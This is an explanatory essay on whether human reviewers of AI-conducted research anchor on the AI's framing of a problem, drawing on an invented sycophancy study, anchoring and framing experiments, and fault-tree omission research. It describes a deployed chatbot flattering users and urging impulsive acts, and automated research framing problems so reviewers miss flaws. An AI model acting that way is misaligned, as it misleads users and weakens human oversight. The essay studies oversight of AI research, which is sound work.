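# Anchoring of human reviewers on AI-supplied problem framings

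## What is a problem framing, and when has a reviewer anchored on one?

A problem framing is a choice of question, scope, success measure and candidate explanations, and every piece of research starts from one. When an artificial intelligence (AI) system plans, runs and writes up a study, it also chooses the framing, and the reviewer sees the problem as the system framed it. Anchoring occurs when the first number, answer or framing a person sees influences their later judgment more than its value as evidence warrants. Psychologists know it best from experiments with numbers. A reviewer would be anchored on the AI's framing if they adopted it and stopped considering reasonable alternatives that the AI never raised.

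### An invented example

Suppose a company asks an AI system to make its chatbot less sycophantic, meaning less inclined to go along with a user's beliefs or wishes at the expense of accuracy. The system devises a new way of training the chatbot and tests the retrained chatbot on 600 factual multiple-choice questions. After each answer, a simulated user objects that the chatbot is wrong. The sycophancy score is the share of correct answers the chatbot abandons after the objection, and it falls from 42% to 17% after the training. A human reviewer recomputes the confidence interval, checks that no test questions leaked into the training data, and asks how many times the system repeated the training. The reviewer doesn't ask whether abandoning correct answers in a quiz is the failure that matters to the company.

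The AI supplied a framing with three parts. The first is the question of whether this training can stop the chatbot from yielding under pressure without making it worse at other tasks. The second is the success measure, which is the score. The third is the set of explanations to compare for the drop: the training, chance, and a general loss of ability. The AI also supplied an answer to the question, that the training works, but this answer is not part of the framing.

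Suppose the reviewer rejects the paper because the system trained the chatbot only once and a single run can be lucky. The system trains five more copies, gets an average score of 21%, and resubmits, and the reviewer accepts. The review was demanding and changed the answer, but the reviewer questioned only whether the score had really fallen and took for granted that the score was the thing to lower. A study that counts how often reviewers reject wrong AI answers would record this as a success but provide no information about the other three layers.

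Each of those layers had a missing alternative, meaning a reasonable framing or explanation that the AI's text never mentions. For the question, the missing alternative concerned the kind of harm seen in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. A company worried about such harm learns little from a quiz on facts.

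There are other measures of sycophancy too. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, identified five main ways researchers measure it, but none of the work they reviewed measured how people perceive it. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) offers a measure validated on 877 people, with separate facets for uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. *Pander Score* (2026) measures how much a model's stated confidence in a claim changes with the user's stance, so a chatbot that kept its answer but began to hedge could do well on the invented score and badly on this one. All 18 models in that study went along with dubious claims much more readily when the user gave them an instruction than in ordinary conversation. Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, argue that any single score is too coarse because two models with equal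 scores may fail for different reasons, such as approval-seeking in one and conflict avoidance in the other.

The most damaging omission is probably the possible explanation that the chatbot has become stubborn and now resists everybody, including users who are right. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, compared how often models adopt a suggestion from the user with how often they adopt the same suggestion from a source described as reliable. For half of the questions, the model's first answer had been wrong and the suggestion was correct. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than its Claude Sonnet 5 because it followed the user 21% of the time, against 78%, but it also followed the reliable source only 27% of the time, against 98%. When the researchers instructed models not to be sycophantic, the models followed both users and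 reliable sources less often. A drop from 42% to 17% could therefore mean that the chatbot has better judgment or that it is less willing to listen. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) includes an easy check that would distinguish the two, in which a simulated user tentatively offers the right answer to 1,000 questions that the model got wrong, and the researchers count how often the model accepts it.

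The wording of a test can also hide an explanation. SycEval, a published sycophancy benchmark, found that models cave more when the user objects before they answer than when the user objects afterward, and attributed the difference to timing. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that in the milder versions of the objections, only the early one named a particular answer for the model to adopt. They added the missing condition, a late objection that also names an answer. Naming an answer by itself changed the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both objections named an answer, the timing effect reversed in three of the five model conditions tested. Rechecking SycEval's statistics could not have exposed this, because the published conditions varied timing and naming together.

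### A comparison that defines anchoring

None of these studies tested reviewers. They establish that the alternatives are reasonable, and leave open how many reviewers of the invented paper would think of them. Finding out takes two groups. One reads the AI's framing. The other provides the unaided baseline, which is what comparable reviewers raise when they have not seen that framing. For a given missing alternative *a*:

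anchoring on the framing, with respect to *a* = P(reviewer raises *a*, unaided) − P(reviewer raises *a*, after reading the AI's framing)

Suppose a coin toss assigns each of 200 reviewers to one of two groups. The unaided group receives the chatbot from before and after training, along with the company's complaint about it, and each reviewer writes down what they would want to know before believing that the chatbot had improved. Thirty of these 100 reviewers mention stubbornness, compared with 12 of the 100 who read the AI's write-up. The difference is 18 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 7 to 29.

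If 30 reviewers in each group had instead raised stubbornness, the AI's omission would have made no difference in review. If only three in each group had, reviewers would be prone to miss the issue even without the AI's framing, and removing that framing would not fix the problem. The difference between the groups can also be negative, because reading a concrete study sometimes leads reviewers to a doubt they would not have thought of when starting from a blank page.

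The baseline depends heavily on which reviewers are in it. *Problem Defining and the Consulting Process*, an article on management consulting, observes that specialists define the same situation as different problems, each in the terms of their own field. For example, an industrial engineer sees an inefficient flow of materials where a colleague sees a faulty organisation chart. Random assignment within one pool of reviewers keeps these differences from biasing the comparison, but the result may not hold for other pools. The experimenters also have to fix the list of alternatives in advance, or they will be tempted to pick ones the reviewers happened to miss. Rare insights require large experiments. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 2%, an experiment needs nearly 600 reviewers in each group.

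Reviewers can raise an alternative without changing the decision. Before the GPT-4o release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The company's offline evaluations looked good, small-scale trials suggested that users liked the model, and no evaluation used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. OpenAI gave these existing measures more weight than the testers' doubt and launched the model. A full account of anchoring would therefore need a second comparison, of how much weight reviewers give an alternative once somebody has raised it.

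### Sound adoption and bias

Agreement with the AI is a poor sign of anchoring. If 90 of 100 reviewers endorse the measure the AI proposed, and 90 of 100 unaided reviewers would have picked the same one, the framing changed nothing. Even where the framing did change reviewers' minds, they may have learned something and had good reason to drop a worse idea. An AI system that has searched the literature more widely than the reviewer may have found a better measure, and may have justified it, for instance by showing that it predicts complaints from real users.

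Whether a reviewer has learned something or shown a bias depends on the support the reviewer had at the time. Shapira and colleagues apply this standard to language models, judging whether a change of mind is warranted by the evidence available beforehand, not by whether the new answer turns out to be true. By the same standard, a reviewer who adopts a well-supported measure has judged soundly even if the measure later fails. Adopting a measure only because it was the one on the page shows a bias, even if it turns out to be excellent.

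The difference in the comparison above counts as anchoring only for alternatives that the AI's evidence leaves open, because a text can give grounds for dropping an alternative without naming it. If the AI's write-up reported that the trained chatbot accepts correct suggestions as often as before, stubbornness would no longer be a plausible explanation, and competent reading should produce a fall from 30 reviewers to 12.

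A reviewer's silence is harder to judge because it can have several causes. People tend to overlook what a description leaves out, but a reviewer may also notice that the system didn't mention stubbornness and conclude that so thorough a system would have done so if it mattered. The strength of that inference depends on how often the system omits things that matter, which few reviewers will know. Reviewers also leave out minor doubts to save space for major ones. Asking both groups to list every doubt would remove some of this noise.

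### The error of the third kind

Statisticians have long called careful work on the wrong problem an error of the third kind. In hypothesis testing, the first two kinds are declaring an effect that does not exist and missing one that does. Kimball (1957) added the third, "giving the right answer to the wrong problem", in *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting*. He worked at Oak Ridge National Laboratory and drew the paper's four cases mostly from his own experience.

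In one case an engineer brought a statistician a list of 19 particle sizes. He said his method could not register anything smaller than 0.7, and he wanted to estimate the mean and variance of a normal distribution from this cut-off sample. The statistician was busy and gave him a paper on truncated normal distributions. In fact, the engineer had let particles settle in a liquid and measured, at successive times, what percentage of them exceeded a certain diameter. The diameters were set by the procedure, not sampled, and the percentages were the data, so the problem called for probit analysis, which fits a curve to percentages. The engineer went back only because one of his intermediate results fell far outside a table in the paper, and in that second, longer conversation the statistician realised his mistake. In another case a researcher telephoned a statistician to ask how to test whether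 two correlations were equal, and was given the standard method for independent correlations. His two correlations came from the same observations and shared a variable. The mistake surfaced when the two men happened to attend the same seminar.

Both statisticians correctly answered the question they heard. A reviewer of AI research is in a similar position, working from the AI's write-up instead of a client's request, though the parallel is loose because Kimball's consultants supplied answers and a reviewer checks one. His remedy, persistently questioning the client, also assumes that the client knows the real purpose of the work. In the invented example, the company knows that purpose, and the reviewer may never speak to the company.

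Researchers can make this error even when they are not rushed. In *Deconstructing Statistical Questions* (1994), Hand accuses many statisticians of pursuing mathematically tractable questions instead of the ones researchers need answered. The same criticism can apply to automated research, since a system that improves a model by trial and error needs a numerical score to improve. Schwartz and Carpenter found the error in public health, where researchers who want to know why the rate of a problem differs between populations or periods instead study why some individuals have it and others do not. Well-conducted research on which people become homeless can still fail to explain a rise in homelessness if the cause affects everyone alike.

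Mitroff and Featheringham (1974), in *On systemic problem solving and the error of the third kind*, redefine the error as a probability, the chance that a person's solution answers a different problem from the one that needed solving. This resembles the Type I and Type II error rates, but calculating it requires knowing what the right problem was. The comparison between groups of reviewers requires only that the missing alternative be reasonable. The error and anchoring can also occur without each other. An AI may solve the wrong problem when the reviewer would have missed the mistake even without seeing the AI's framing, and a reviewer may anchor on a framing that happens to be right.

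Kimball also observed that errors of the third kind become known only when somebody corrects them, and he thought there must be many uncorrected errors for each corrected one. Even a large collection of cases therefore cannot show how often reviewers let a wrong problem through.

### Why the volume of review has grown

Opportunities for anchoring are increasing. arXiv, the largest repository of papers that have not yet passed peer review, received 20,569 submissions in September 2024, 26,646 a year later and 40,363 in September 2026, according to the Polish broadcaster RMF24's *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?* The Spanish site Xataka's *El mayor repositorio científico del mundo ha colapsado tras recibir 40.000 pre-prints* (2026) reports that arXiv has 150 to 300 volunteer moderators and now limits each submitter to two papers a month. Both outlets blame AI for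 the growth, although the totals do not separate AI-written papers from the rest. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) reports that a leading AI conference received nearly 29,000 submissions for 2026, about twice the previous year's number, and tripled its reviewing committee to 28,000 people.

Research that AI systems carry out from start to finish gives human reviewers more to check. Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents write a short paper for each of 1,601 training methods, because people could not have inspected so many by rerunning them (*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, 2026). Humans still chose the project's success measures. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible later stage in which agents also generate the metrics and research paradigms, and people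 evaluate the output much as a funding body evaluates the results of a grant.

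## What do the classic experiments on anchoring and framing show?

Psychologists have mostly studied anchoring by showing people a number and then asking them to estimate something. In the best-known experiment, reported in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants to get a number between 0 and 100. The participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage by moving up or down from it. The median estimate was 25 in the group that started from 10 and 45 in the group that started from 65. Paying people for accuracy did not shrink the gap. The wheel's number carried no information about the United Nations, so the gap can't be a sensible response to evidence.

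### The anchoring index

Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*, developed a way to compare such results across questions. Their anchoring index divides the distance between the two groups' median estimates by the distance between the two anchors:

anchoring index = (median after high anchor − median after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

For the wheel of fortune, this gives (45 − 25) / (65 − 10) = 20/55, or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchor made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates differed by as much as the anchors did.

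Jacowitz and Kahneman also had a calibration group estimate each quantity without seeing an anchor, and set their anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of that group's answers. The calibration group serves as an unaided baseline, so it shows how far each anchor moved estimates. The two medians published for the wheel experiment don't show each anchor's separate effect. If people who never saw the wheel had given a median of 30, for example, the low anchor would have moved estimates 5 points out of a possible 20, and the high anchor 15 out of a possible 35.

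### Three accounts of the pull

Researchers still disagree about why the number has this effect. Tversky and Kahneman attributed it to insufficient adjustment, in which people start at the anchor, move away from it and stop too soon. In a later version of this account, people stop at the first value that seems plausible. Someone who finds anything between 25% and 45% plausible would move down from an anchor of 65% to 45%, or up from an anchor of 10% to 25%.

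If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should end up closer to the anchor. Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, made this prediction exact by describing adjustment as a series of equal jumps with pauses between them:

adjustment after time t = (t / length of pause, rounded down) × size of jump, up to a maximum number of jumps

If people estimate by adjusting step by step from an anchor, those with less time should give answers closer to it. Someone who starts at 65 and moves down 5 points every second would reach 45 after four seconds but only 55 after two. In four preregistered studies with 898 participants, Röseler and colleagues found no such effect of time. In one study, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers after a hint that was either double or about half the true length, and some had only two minutes for the whole list.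 Estimates averaged 1,567 km longer after high hints than after low ones, and the time limit did not significantly increase this difference. People with the limit worked about twice as fast as the others but reported hardly any more time pressure, which weakens the test. The other three studies limited the time for each item and also found no effect.

Strack and Mussweiler had earlier objected that adjustment can't explain why an anchor works when it is already a plausible answer, since people have no reason to move away from it. Their *Explaining the Enigmatic Anchoring Effect* (1997) proposed selective accessibility instead. To decide whether the Mississippi is longer or shorter than 3,000 miles, a person imagines a river of about that length and recalls facts that fit, such as how far the United States extends from north to south. Those facts are still fresh in mind when the person estimates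 the length, and they pull the estimate towards 3,000.

The account predicts that an anchor will affect an estimate only when the recalled facts apply to what the person has to estimate. In one test, 32 students compared a dimension of the Brandenburg Gate or Cologne Cathedral with a high or low number and then estimated either the same dimension or a different one. For example, a student might say whether the Gate was taller or shorter than 150 metres and then estimate its width. The high-anchor and low-anchor groups' estimates differed by 1.75 standard deviations when the dimension stayed the same, but by only 0.24 when it changed. If the number alone had caused the effect, changing the dimension should not have mattered. These figures are imprecise because each condition had only about eight students.

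Later evidence on selective accessibility is mixed. Bahník and Strack (2016), in *Overlap of accessible information undermines the anchoring effect*, reasoned that an anchor should add nothing if the estimation question already brings the same facts to mind, and they reported a weaker effect when it did. *Anchoring does not activate examples associated with the anchor value* describes a more direct test, in which people compared an item with the anchor and then named an example from the item's category. The anchor did not make them more likely to name examples that matched it. Röseler and colleagues consider selective accessibility falsified, while *Both Insufficient Adjustment and Selective Accessibility Exist in the Anchoring* argues that both mechanisms play a role.

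The third account is scale distortion, which Frederick and Mochon introduced in *A Scale Distortion Theory of Anchoring* (2012). On this view, the anchor changes how people use the numbers but not what they believe about the object. After thinking about 10%, a person feels that 30% is a lot, so they use a smaller number to express the same vague impression of "a modest share". Frederick and Mochon found that people gave a lower weight for a giraffe if they had just estimated the weight of a wolf. The theory predicts that an anchor should affect any later judgment on the same scale, even of a different object, and that other numbers on that scale should displace the anchor. *Anchoring without scale distortion* reports that anchors still influenced estimates after twelve intervening questions with other values on the same scale, and that the number people considered just before the estimate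 had little effect.

All three accounts may be incomplete. *Extremeness Aversion Is a Cause of Anchoring* (2018) adds that people dislike making adjustments that feel extreme. Participants first considered either a small or a large distance from the anchor, chosen openly at random using the last digit of their phone number. Those who considered the small distance adjusted less.

Selective accessibility extends most naturally from a number to a problem framing, because it describes a search for evidence that supports a hypothesis, and the number only supplies that hypothesis. If the reviewer of the invented sycophancy paper asks whether the AI's score is a good measure, the question may bring to mind reasons why it is, and those reasons will still be fresh when the reviewer judges the paper. *Overcoming the Inevitable Anchoring Effect* (Mussweiler and Strack, 2000) draws on this idea to propose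 considering the opposite as a remedy.

Insufficient adjustment applies more loosely to problem framings. Tversky and Kahneman wrote that the starting point "may be suggested by the formulation of the problem". A reviewer might start with the AI's design and ask for another control or a second test set until the paper seems acceptable, without reaching a different question. But framings don't lie along a line, so it is unclear what would count as adjusting too little. Scale distortion doesn't apply to framings, because it concerns how people use a response scale, and a reviewer who proposes another question isn't using one.

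The account that extends best to ideas has failed some of the tests designed for it. Those tests used numbers, so they don't rule out a similar process with ideas. Röseler and colleagues mention a 2019 experiment by Yik and others that used verbal anchors and had people infer the feelings of characters in stories. Time pressure strengthened the anchoring. But the researchers still chose what the participants would judge.

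### Estate agents and judges

Reviewers usually know their field, so studies of experts are more relevant to them than studies of students guessing about rivers. Northcraft and Neale (1987), in *Experts, Amateurs, and Real Estate*, had estate agents and students tour a house in Tucson, Arizona, and read a packet of information about it. The house was listed at $74,900, but each packet gave one of four other prices: $65,900, $71,900, $77,900 or $83,900. The agents' average valuation was $67,811 after the lowest price and $75,190 after the highest. That is an anchoring index of 0.41, calculated from averages instead of medians, compared with 0.48 for the students. Most of the agents did not name the listing price among their main considerations. Da Silva, Matsushita and colleagues (2019), in *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability*, found larger indices, 0.67 for agents and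 0.86 for students.

These figures probably overstate the bias. A listing price is evidence about a house's value, because whoever sets it usually knows something about the property and the local market. The agents in Tucson could not have known that the experimenters had changed it, so it was reasonable for them to move their estimates some way towards it.

The same problem affects the evidence that prosecutors' demands influence sentences, because a demand may reflect a real assessment of the crime. According to *Anchoring effect*, a textbook chapter, judges who considered a demand for 34 months in prison gave sentences almost 8 months longer than judges who considered a demand for 12 months, an index of about 0.36. *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences* (Englich, Mussweiler and Strack, 2006) avoided this problem in one of its three experiments. In that experiment, 52 German legal professionals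 considered a shoplifting case and determined the prosecutor's demand by rolling a pair of dice loaded to total 3 or 9. The average sentence was 5.28 months after a 3 and 7.81 months after a 9, an index of about 0.42, even though the participants had produced the number themselves and could see that it was arbitrary.

Expertise affects how people respond to precise anchors. *How and Why Different Forms of Expertise Moderate Anchor Precision* notes that amateurs follow a price more closely the more precise it is, whereas a very precise price, such as €978,781.63 for a house, can backfire with experts. But knowing a subject well does not reliably protect people from anchoring. In *What have I just done?*, anchors influenced people estimating their own recent behaviour as easily as people estimating somebody else's.

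For a reviewer of AI research, the experiments with estate agents and lawyers are useful mainly as evidence that professional experience doesn't make people immune to anchoring. The researchers asked these experts for a price or a sentence. The experiments did not measure whether the experts overlooked a consideration they would otherwise have raised.

### Where anchoring replicates and where it fails

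Numerical anchoring has held up better than many findings in psychology. In *Investigating Variation in Replicability*, Klein and colleagues (2014) repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with 36 samples and more than 6,000 people, and the effect appeared on all four. The standardised effect was larger than in the original. *Is anchoring a reliable cognitive bias*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explains that this doesn't mean the anchors moved people further. A standardised effect is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the answers, and the difference itself was smaller in the replication. The original figure also came from a different design and averaged 15 questions.

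*Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, the newest meta-analysis, combines 2,601 effect sizes. The average effect is 0.825 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.765 to 0.884), and it remains large after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results. But about 94% of the variation among the effects comes from real differences between studies and about 6% from sampling error, so 0.825 is a poor forecast of the effect in any new setting.

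Anchoring is weaker or absent when the anchor is a random number, when it measures a different quantity from the one being estimated, and when people see it without comparing anything to it. Incentives and attempts to remove the bias also reduce it, although incentives made no difference in the wheel-of-fortune study. The weaker effect of random numbers suggests that part of what researchers call anchoring is people treating a number as information, often with good reason. An AI system's choice of success measure is never random, so it might influence a reviewer more than a wheel of fortune would, but more of that influence might also be justified.

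The evidence is especially weak for anchors that people merely see. Replication Index's *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust* (2021), a researcher's blog post, concludes that numbers unrelated to the question do not influence estimates just by being present, and notes that Shanks and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2020 from a meta-analysis and new experiments. This may matter little in peer review, where reviewers have to work through the framing in detail.

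The evidence is also weaker for anchoring's effect on what people would pay. Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec reported in 2003 that an arbitrary number could strongly influence how much people would pay for ordinary goods. Collins, in *Replicating anchoring effects*, quotes an attempt by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis to repeat the experiment, which found very weak anchoring for common goods and none for lotteries. *Anchoring in economics*, a meta-analysis of 53 studies of what people would pay or accept, found a moderate effect, smaller than in the early reports.

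Röseler, Weber and colleagues examined more than 50,000 anchored estimates in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* and concluded that existing methods can't reliably measure how susceptible an individual is to anchoring. An organisation would therefore have no good test for selecting reviewers who resist anchors.

### Framing: same facts or different considerations

Researchers varied a number in the experiments above, but in framing experiments they vary the description. Tversky and Kahneman's 1974 article included something close to a framing experiment, in which high school students had five seconds to estimate a product. The median answer was 2,250 for students who saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 and 512 for students who saw the same numbers in ascending order. The correct answer is 40,320. The students apparently multiplied the first few numbers and extrapolated,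 so the order of the numbers determined their starting point.

The classic framing experiment is the disease problem, from Tversky and Kahneman's *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). Participants chose between two programmes to fight a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first. Another group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the first, although the outcomes were the same.

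Klein and colleagues replicated this result too, at roughly half its original size. Researchers also dispute whether the two descriptions are equivalent. Mandel (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Reveal Irrational Choice?*, argued that many people read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and found that the effect disappeared when the text said "exactly 200". If he is right, some participants were responding sensibly to what they took to be different facts.

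The disease problem is meant to be a case of equivalence framing, which describes the same facts in logically equivalent ways. In the invented sycophancy paper, the AI could report that the share of correct answers the chatbot abandons fell from 42% to 17%, or that the share it keeps rose from 58% to 83%. A reviewer can undo this kind of framing by subtracting each percentage from 100.

Emphasis framing describes an issue in a way that makes some considerations more prominent than others. In *Media Framing of a Civil Liberties Conflict and Its Effect on Tolerance*, Nelson, Clawson and Oxley (1997) showed people one of two television news reports about a planned Ku Klux Klan rally. One presented the rally as a matter of free speech and the other as a threat to public order. Viewers of the free-speech report were more willing to tolerate the rally. Neither report can be derived from the other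 by calculation, and a viewer may have had good reason to give free speech more weight after hearing the case for it. An AI write-up that describes sycophancy as a failure to defend correct answers resembles these reports more than the disease problem, because it directs attention away from flattery and from encouragement of impulsive acts.

People outside the laboratory often hear more than one side of an issue. Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested how competing arguments affect opinion. In one experiment, on a proposal to limit urban growth, some participants read arguments from only one side, some read arguments from both, and a control group read none. The researchers had used pretests to sort the arguments into strong ones, such as preserving open space (for) or raising the cost of housing (against), and weak ones, such as the claim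 that the question was too complicated for voters. A strong argument on its own moved opinion. When participants read a strong argument from each side, their average opinion was close to the control group's. Strength mattered more than repetition, and a weak argument set against a strong one could push people further towards the strong side.

This is encouraging for AI-produced research only if somebody supplies a strong competing framing. Chong and Druckman wrote both sides, but a reviewer often sees only one write-up and has to come up with the other side alone. The backfire effect also suggests that a token objection could make the AI's framing look better than before, although the participants in these experiments weren't judging research.

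### Shifting an estimate and choosing the scale

A numerical anchor shifts an estimate along a scale that the question has already fixed. Everyone who watched the wheel of fortune estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations, and researchers can calculate an anchoring index because the answers share that scale. A problem framing determines which scale is used. If the reviewer in the invented example reads that the chatbot abandons 17% of its correct answers and then guesses that the true rate is about 20%, the 17% may have acted as an anchor in the classic sense. The AI's decision to count abandoned answers at all influences the reviewer in a different way. An anchoring index can't measure this influence, because there is no numerical distance between "abandons correct answers" and "encourages impulsive acts". Measuring it requires a comparison with the unaided baseline.

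Emphasis framing comes closer, but participants in those experiments usually know what they are deciding. Viewers of both news reports, for example, were asked about the same rally. A reviewer who accepts the AI's framing may never consider the equivalent question, such as whether the company should worry about flattery.

The Brandenburg Gate experiment suggests one way the two influences could interact. The anchor lost most of its effect when the question was about a different dimension. By analogy, a reviewer who replaced the AI's score with a different measure might avoid being anchored by the 17%. But Strack and Mussweiler changed the dimension for their participants, while a reviewer would have to think of changing the measure unprompted.

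## Why do people overlook what a problem description leaves out?

Before a reviewer can replace an AI's success measure with a better one, they have to notice that the write-up left something out. In the 1970s, psychologists began to study how well people notice such gaps, using fault trees, a tool from nuclear safety. A fault tree is a diagram that starts from a failure, such as a leak of radioactive waste, and branches into the events that could cause it. Engineers estimate how likely each event is, but someone has to decide which events to include, and any cause they leave out gets no estimate.

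### The car that won't start

Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, studied a more familiar failure, a car that won't start. Six branches of their tree named types of problem: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine, and mischief. Most of these were divided into specific causes, such as lights left on with the motor off. A seventh branch was labelled "all other problems". Participants imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and estimated how many each branch accounted for.

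The researchers gave 93 college students the full tree and 55 others a pruned one. For 29 of the 55, the tree lacked the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. For the other 26, it lacked the battery, the fuel system and the engine. The instructions didn't mention the pruning, but they warned that the named categories probably didn't cover every possibility. A student who noticed that the ignition system was missing should have counted ignition failures under "all other problems".

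On average, students who saw the tree with branches missing shifted little of those branches' share to "all other problems". *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) reports that students with the full tree attributed 39.0% of failures to the starting system, the ignition system and mischief together, and 7.8% to "all other problems". With those three branches removed, "all other problems" should have risen to 46.8%, but it rose only to 14.0%.

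Even this small rise is poor evidence that the students noticed a gap. People who had completely forgotten the three branches would still have had 100 delays to distribute. If they had spread them over the remaining branches in the old proportions, "all other problems" would have risen to 12.8% (7.8/61.1), and the battery's share would have risen from 26.4% to 43.2%, exactly the figure the students gave for it.

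The same calculation is possible for the other students and for a group of professional mechanics. Each percentage is the share of failures attributed to "all other problems".

| Group and missing branches | Full tree | Pruned tree, if people forgot the missing branches | Pruned tree, actual answers | Pruned tree, if people fully allowed for them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 12.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
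| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 16.7% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 9.7% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as lay people. That seems a little harsh, because the mechanics made about a third of the adjustment needed to fully account for the missing branches, while students with the same pruned tree made less than a twentieth. These fractions are rough, since only 13 mechanics saw the full tree and 16 the pruned one. Still, the mechanics gave the missing causes less than half the weight they should have.

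In a second study with the same result, people who saw a pruned tree, with some causes left out, also judged starting failures of all kinds to be less likely. If the same happens in research review, a conclusion may look safer to reviewers when the write-up lists fewer ways it could be wrong.

The "should have" figures come from the students who saw the full tree, not from garage records. Those students may have given the named causes too much weight, because naming a cause may inflate its importance. Fischhoff and colleagues found that a branch seemed more important when they presented it as two separate branches. The experiments show that the drawing changed people's estimates by a large amount, but not which group was closer to the truth.

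The participants in these experiments may also differ from reviewers. Patrick Graydon objected that none of them had the job of checking the tree. They used it as an aid to another task, and a sceptical critic might do better. Squair (2014) replied in *NYTimes: The Next Accident Awaits*, a post to a mailing list on system safety, by citing a 2006 examination of three safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Greenwell and colleagues found omitted evidence in all three. The one on European airspace left out how different geographical areas might interact. Squair presumed that regulators had reviewed these documents before publication. If so, people whose job is to find omissions can still miss them, but three cases can't show how often this happens, or whether the reviewers would have thought of the missing points without reading the documents.

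### Why the missing causes get so little weight

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. A fault tree with a battery branch reminds people of flat batteries, but if the ignition branch is missing, they have to think of faulty spark plugs by themselves.

Hirt and Castellan (1988) suggested that participants may have assigned the missing causes to the remaining branches rather than forgotten them. Many car troubles fit under more than one heading. If the tree has no branch for the starting system, a person might reasonably count a bad connection between the battery and the starter as a battery problem. The battery's share would then grow, and "all other problems" would not need to grow as much.

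A third possibility is that people trust whoever drew the tree. A competent engineer would presumably give each major cause its own branch, so anything left over should be minor. The low estimate for "all other problems" would then be a sensible inference. A reviewer may likewise assume that stubbornness was left out because it is minor.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested all three explanations. They varied the credibility of the story that came with the tree, and separately observed which causes people generated and how they sorted causes into categories. Availability was the broad problem, and ambiguous categories added to it wherever a tree's designers couldn't eliminate the ambiguity. Participants had clear expectations about what a credible fault tree looks like, but credibility explained none of the shortfall.

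This result is evidence against the charitable explanation that reviewers say nothing about a missing cause because they trust the source to be thorough. If that were why people gave unnamed causes little weight, a careless source should make them more alert. But if the causes don't come to mind, distrust may not help much, and several reviewers of one write-up may all miss the same thing. Russo and Kolzow, however, studied estimates about a fault tree. A reviewer of AI research may have much stronger beliefs about how thorough the system is, so trust could matter more there.

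### Support theory

Tversky and Koehler developed a general account of these effects in *Support Theory* (1994). They proposed that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, which they call hypotheses, and not to the events themselves. "Death in an accident" and "death in a traffic accident, by drowning, by electrocution or in any other accident" describe the same event but are different hypotheses. Each has a degree of support, written *s*, which is the strength of the evidence for it as the person sees it at that moment. When somebody weighs hypothesis A against hypothesis B, and one of the two must be true, the theory gives:

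judged probability of A = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

To unpack a hypothesis is to replace a broad description with a list of its parts. If B covers exactly the separate possibilities B₁ and B₂, then:

s(B) ≤ s(B₁) + s(B₂)

Ordinary probability theory requires the two sides to be equal because they refer to the same event, but support theory allows the list to have more support, since it reminds people of possibilities they would have overlooked or makes those possibilities more vivid. Unpacking A therefore tends to raise A's judged probability, and unpacking B tends to lower it.

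The reviewer of the invented sycophancy paper is wondering why the chatbot now abandons fewer correct answers. The explanation "the chatbot has better judgment" has a support of 6. Chance and a general loss of ability, which the write-up mentions, each have a support of 1, as does "some other explanation". The reviewer therefore gives better judgment a probability of 6/(6 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 67%, and leaves 11% for all the explanations the AI didn't mention.

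Now suppose a colleague asks whether the chatbot might have become stubborn. The reviewer finds this quite plausible and gives it a support of 3, leaving "some other explanation" at 1. The probability of better judgment falls to 6/(6 + 1 + 1 + 3 + 1), or 50%. Stubbornness gets 25% and other explanations get 8%, so the possibilities that previously shared 11% now share 33%, even though the reviewer has learned nothing new about the chatbot.

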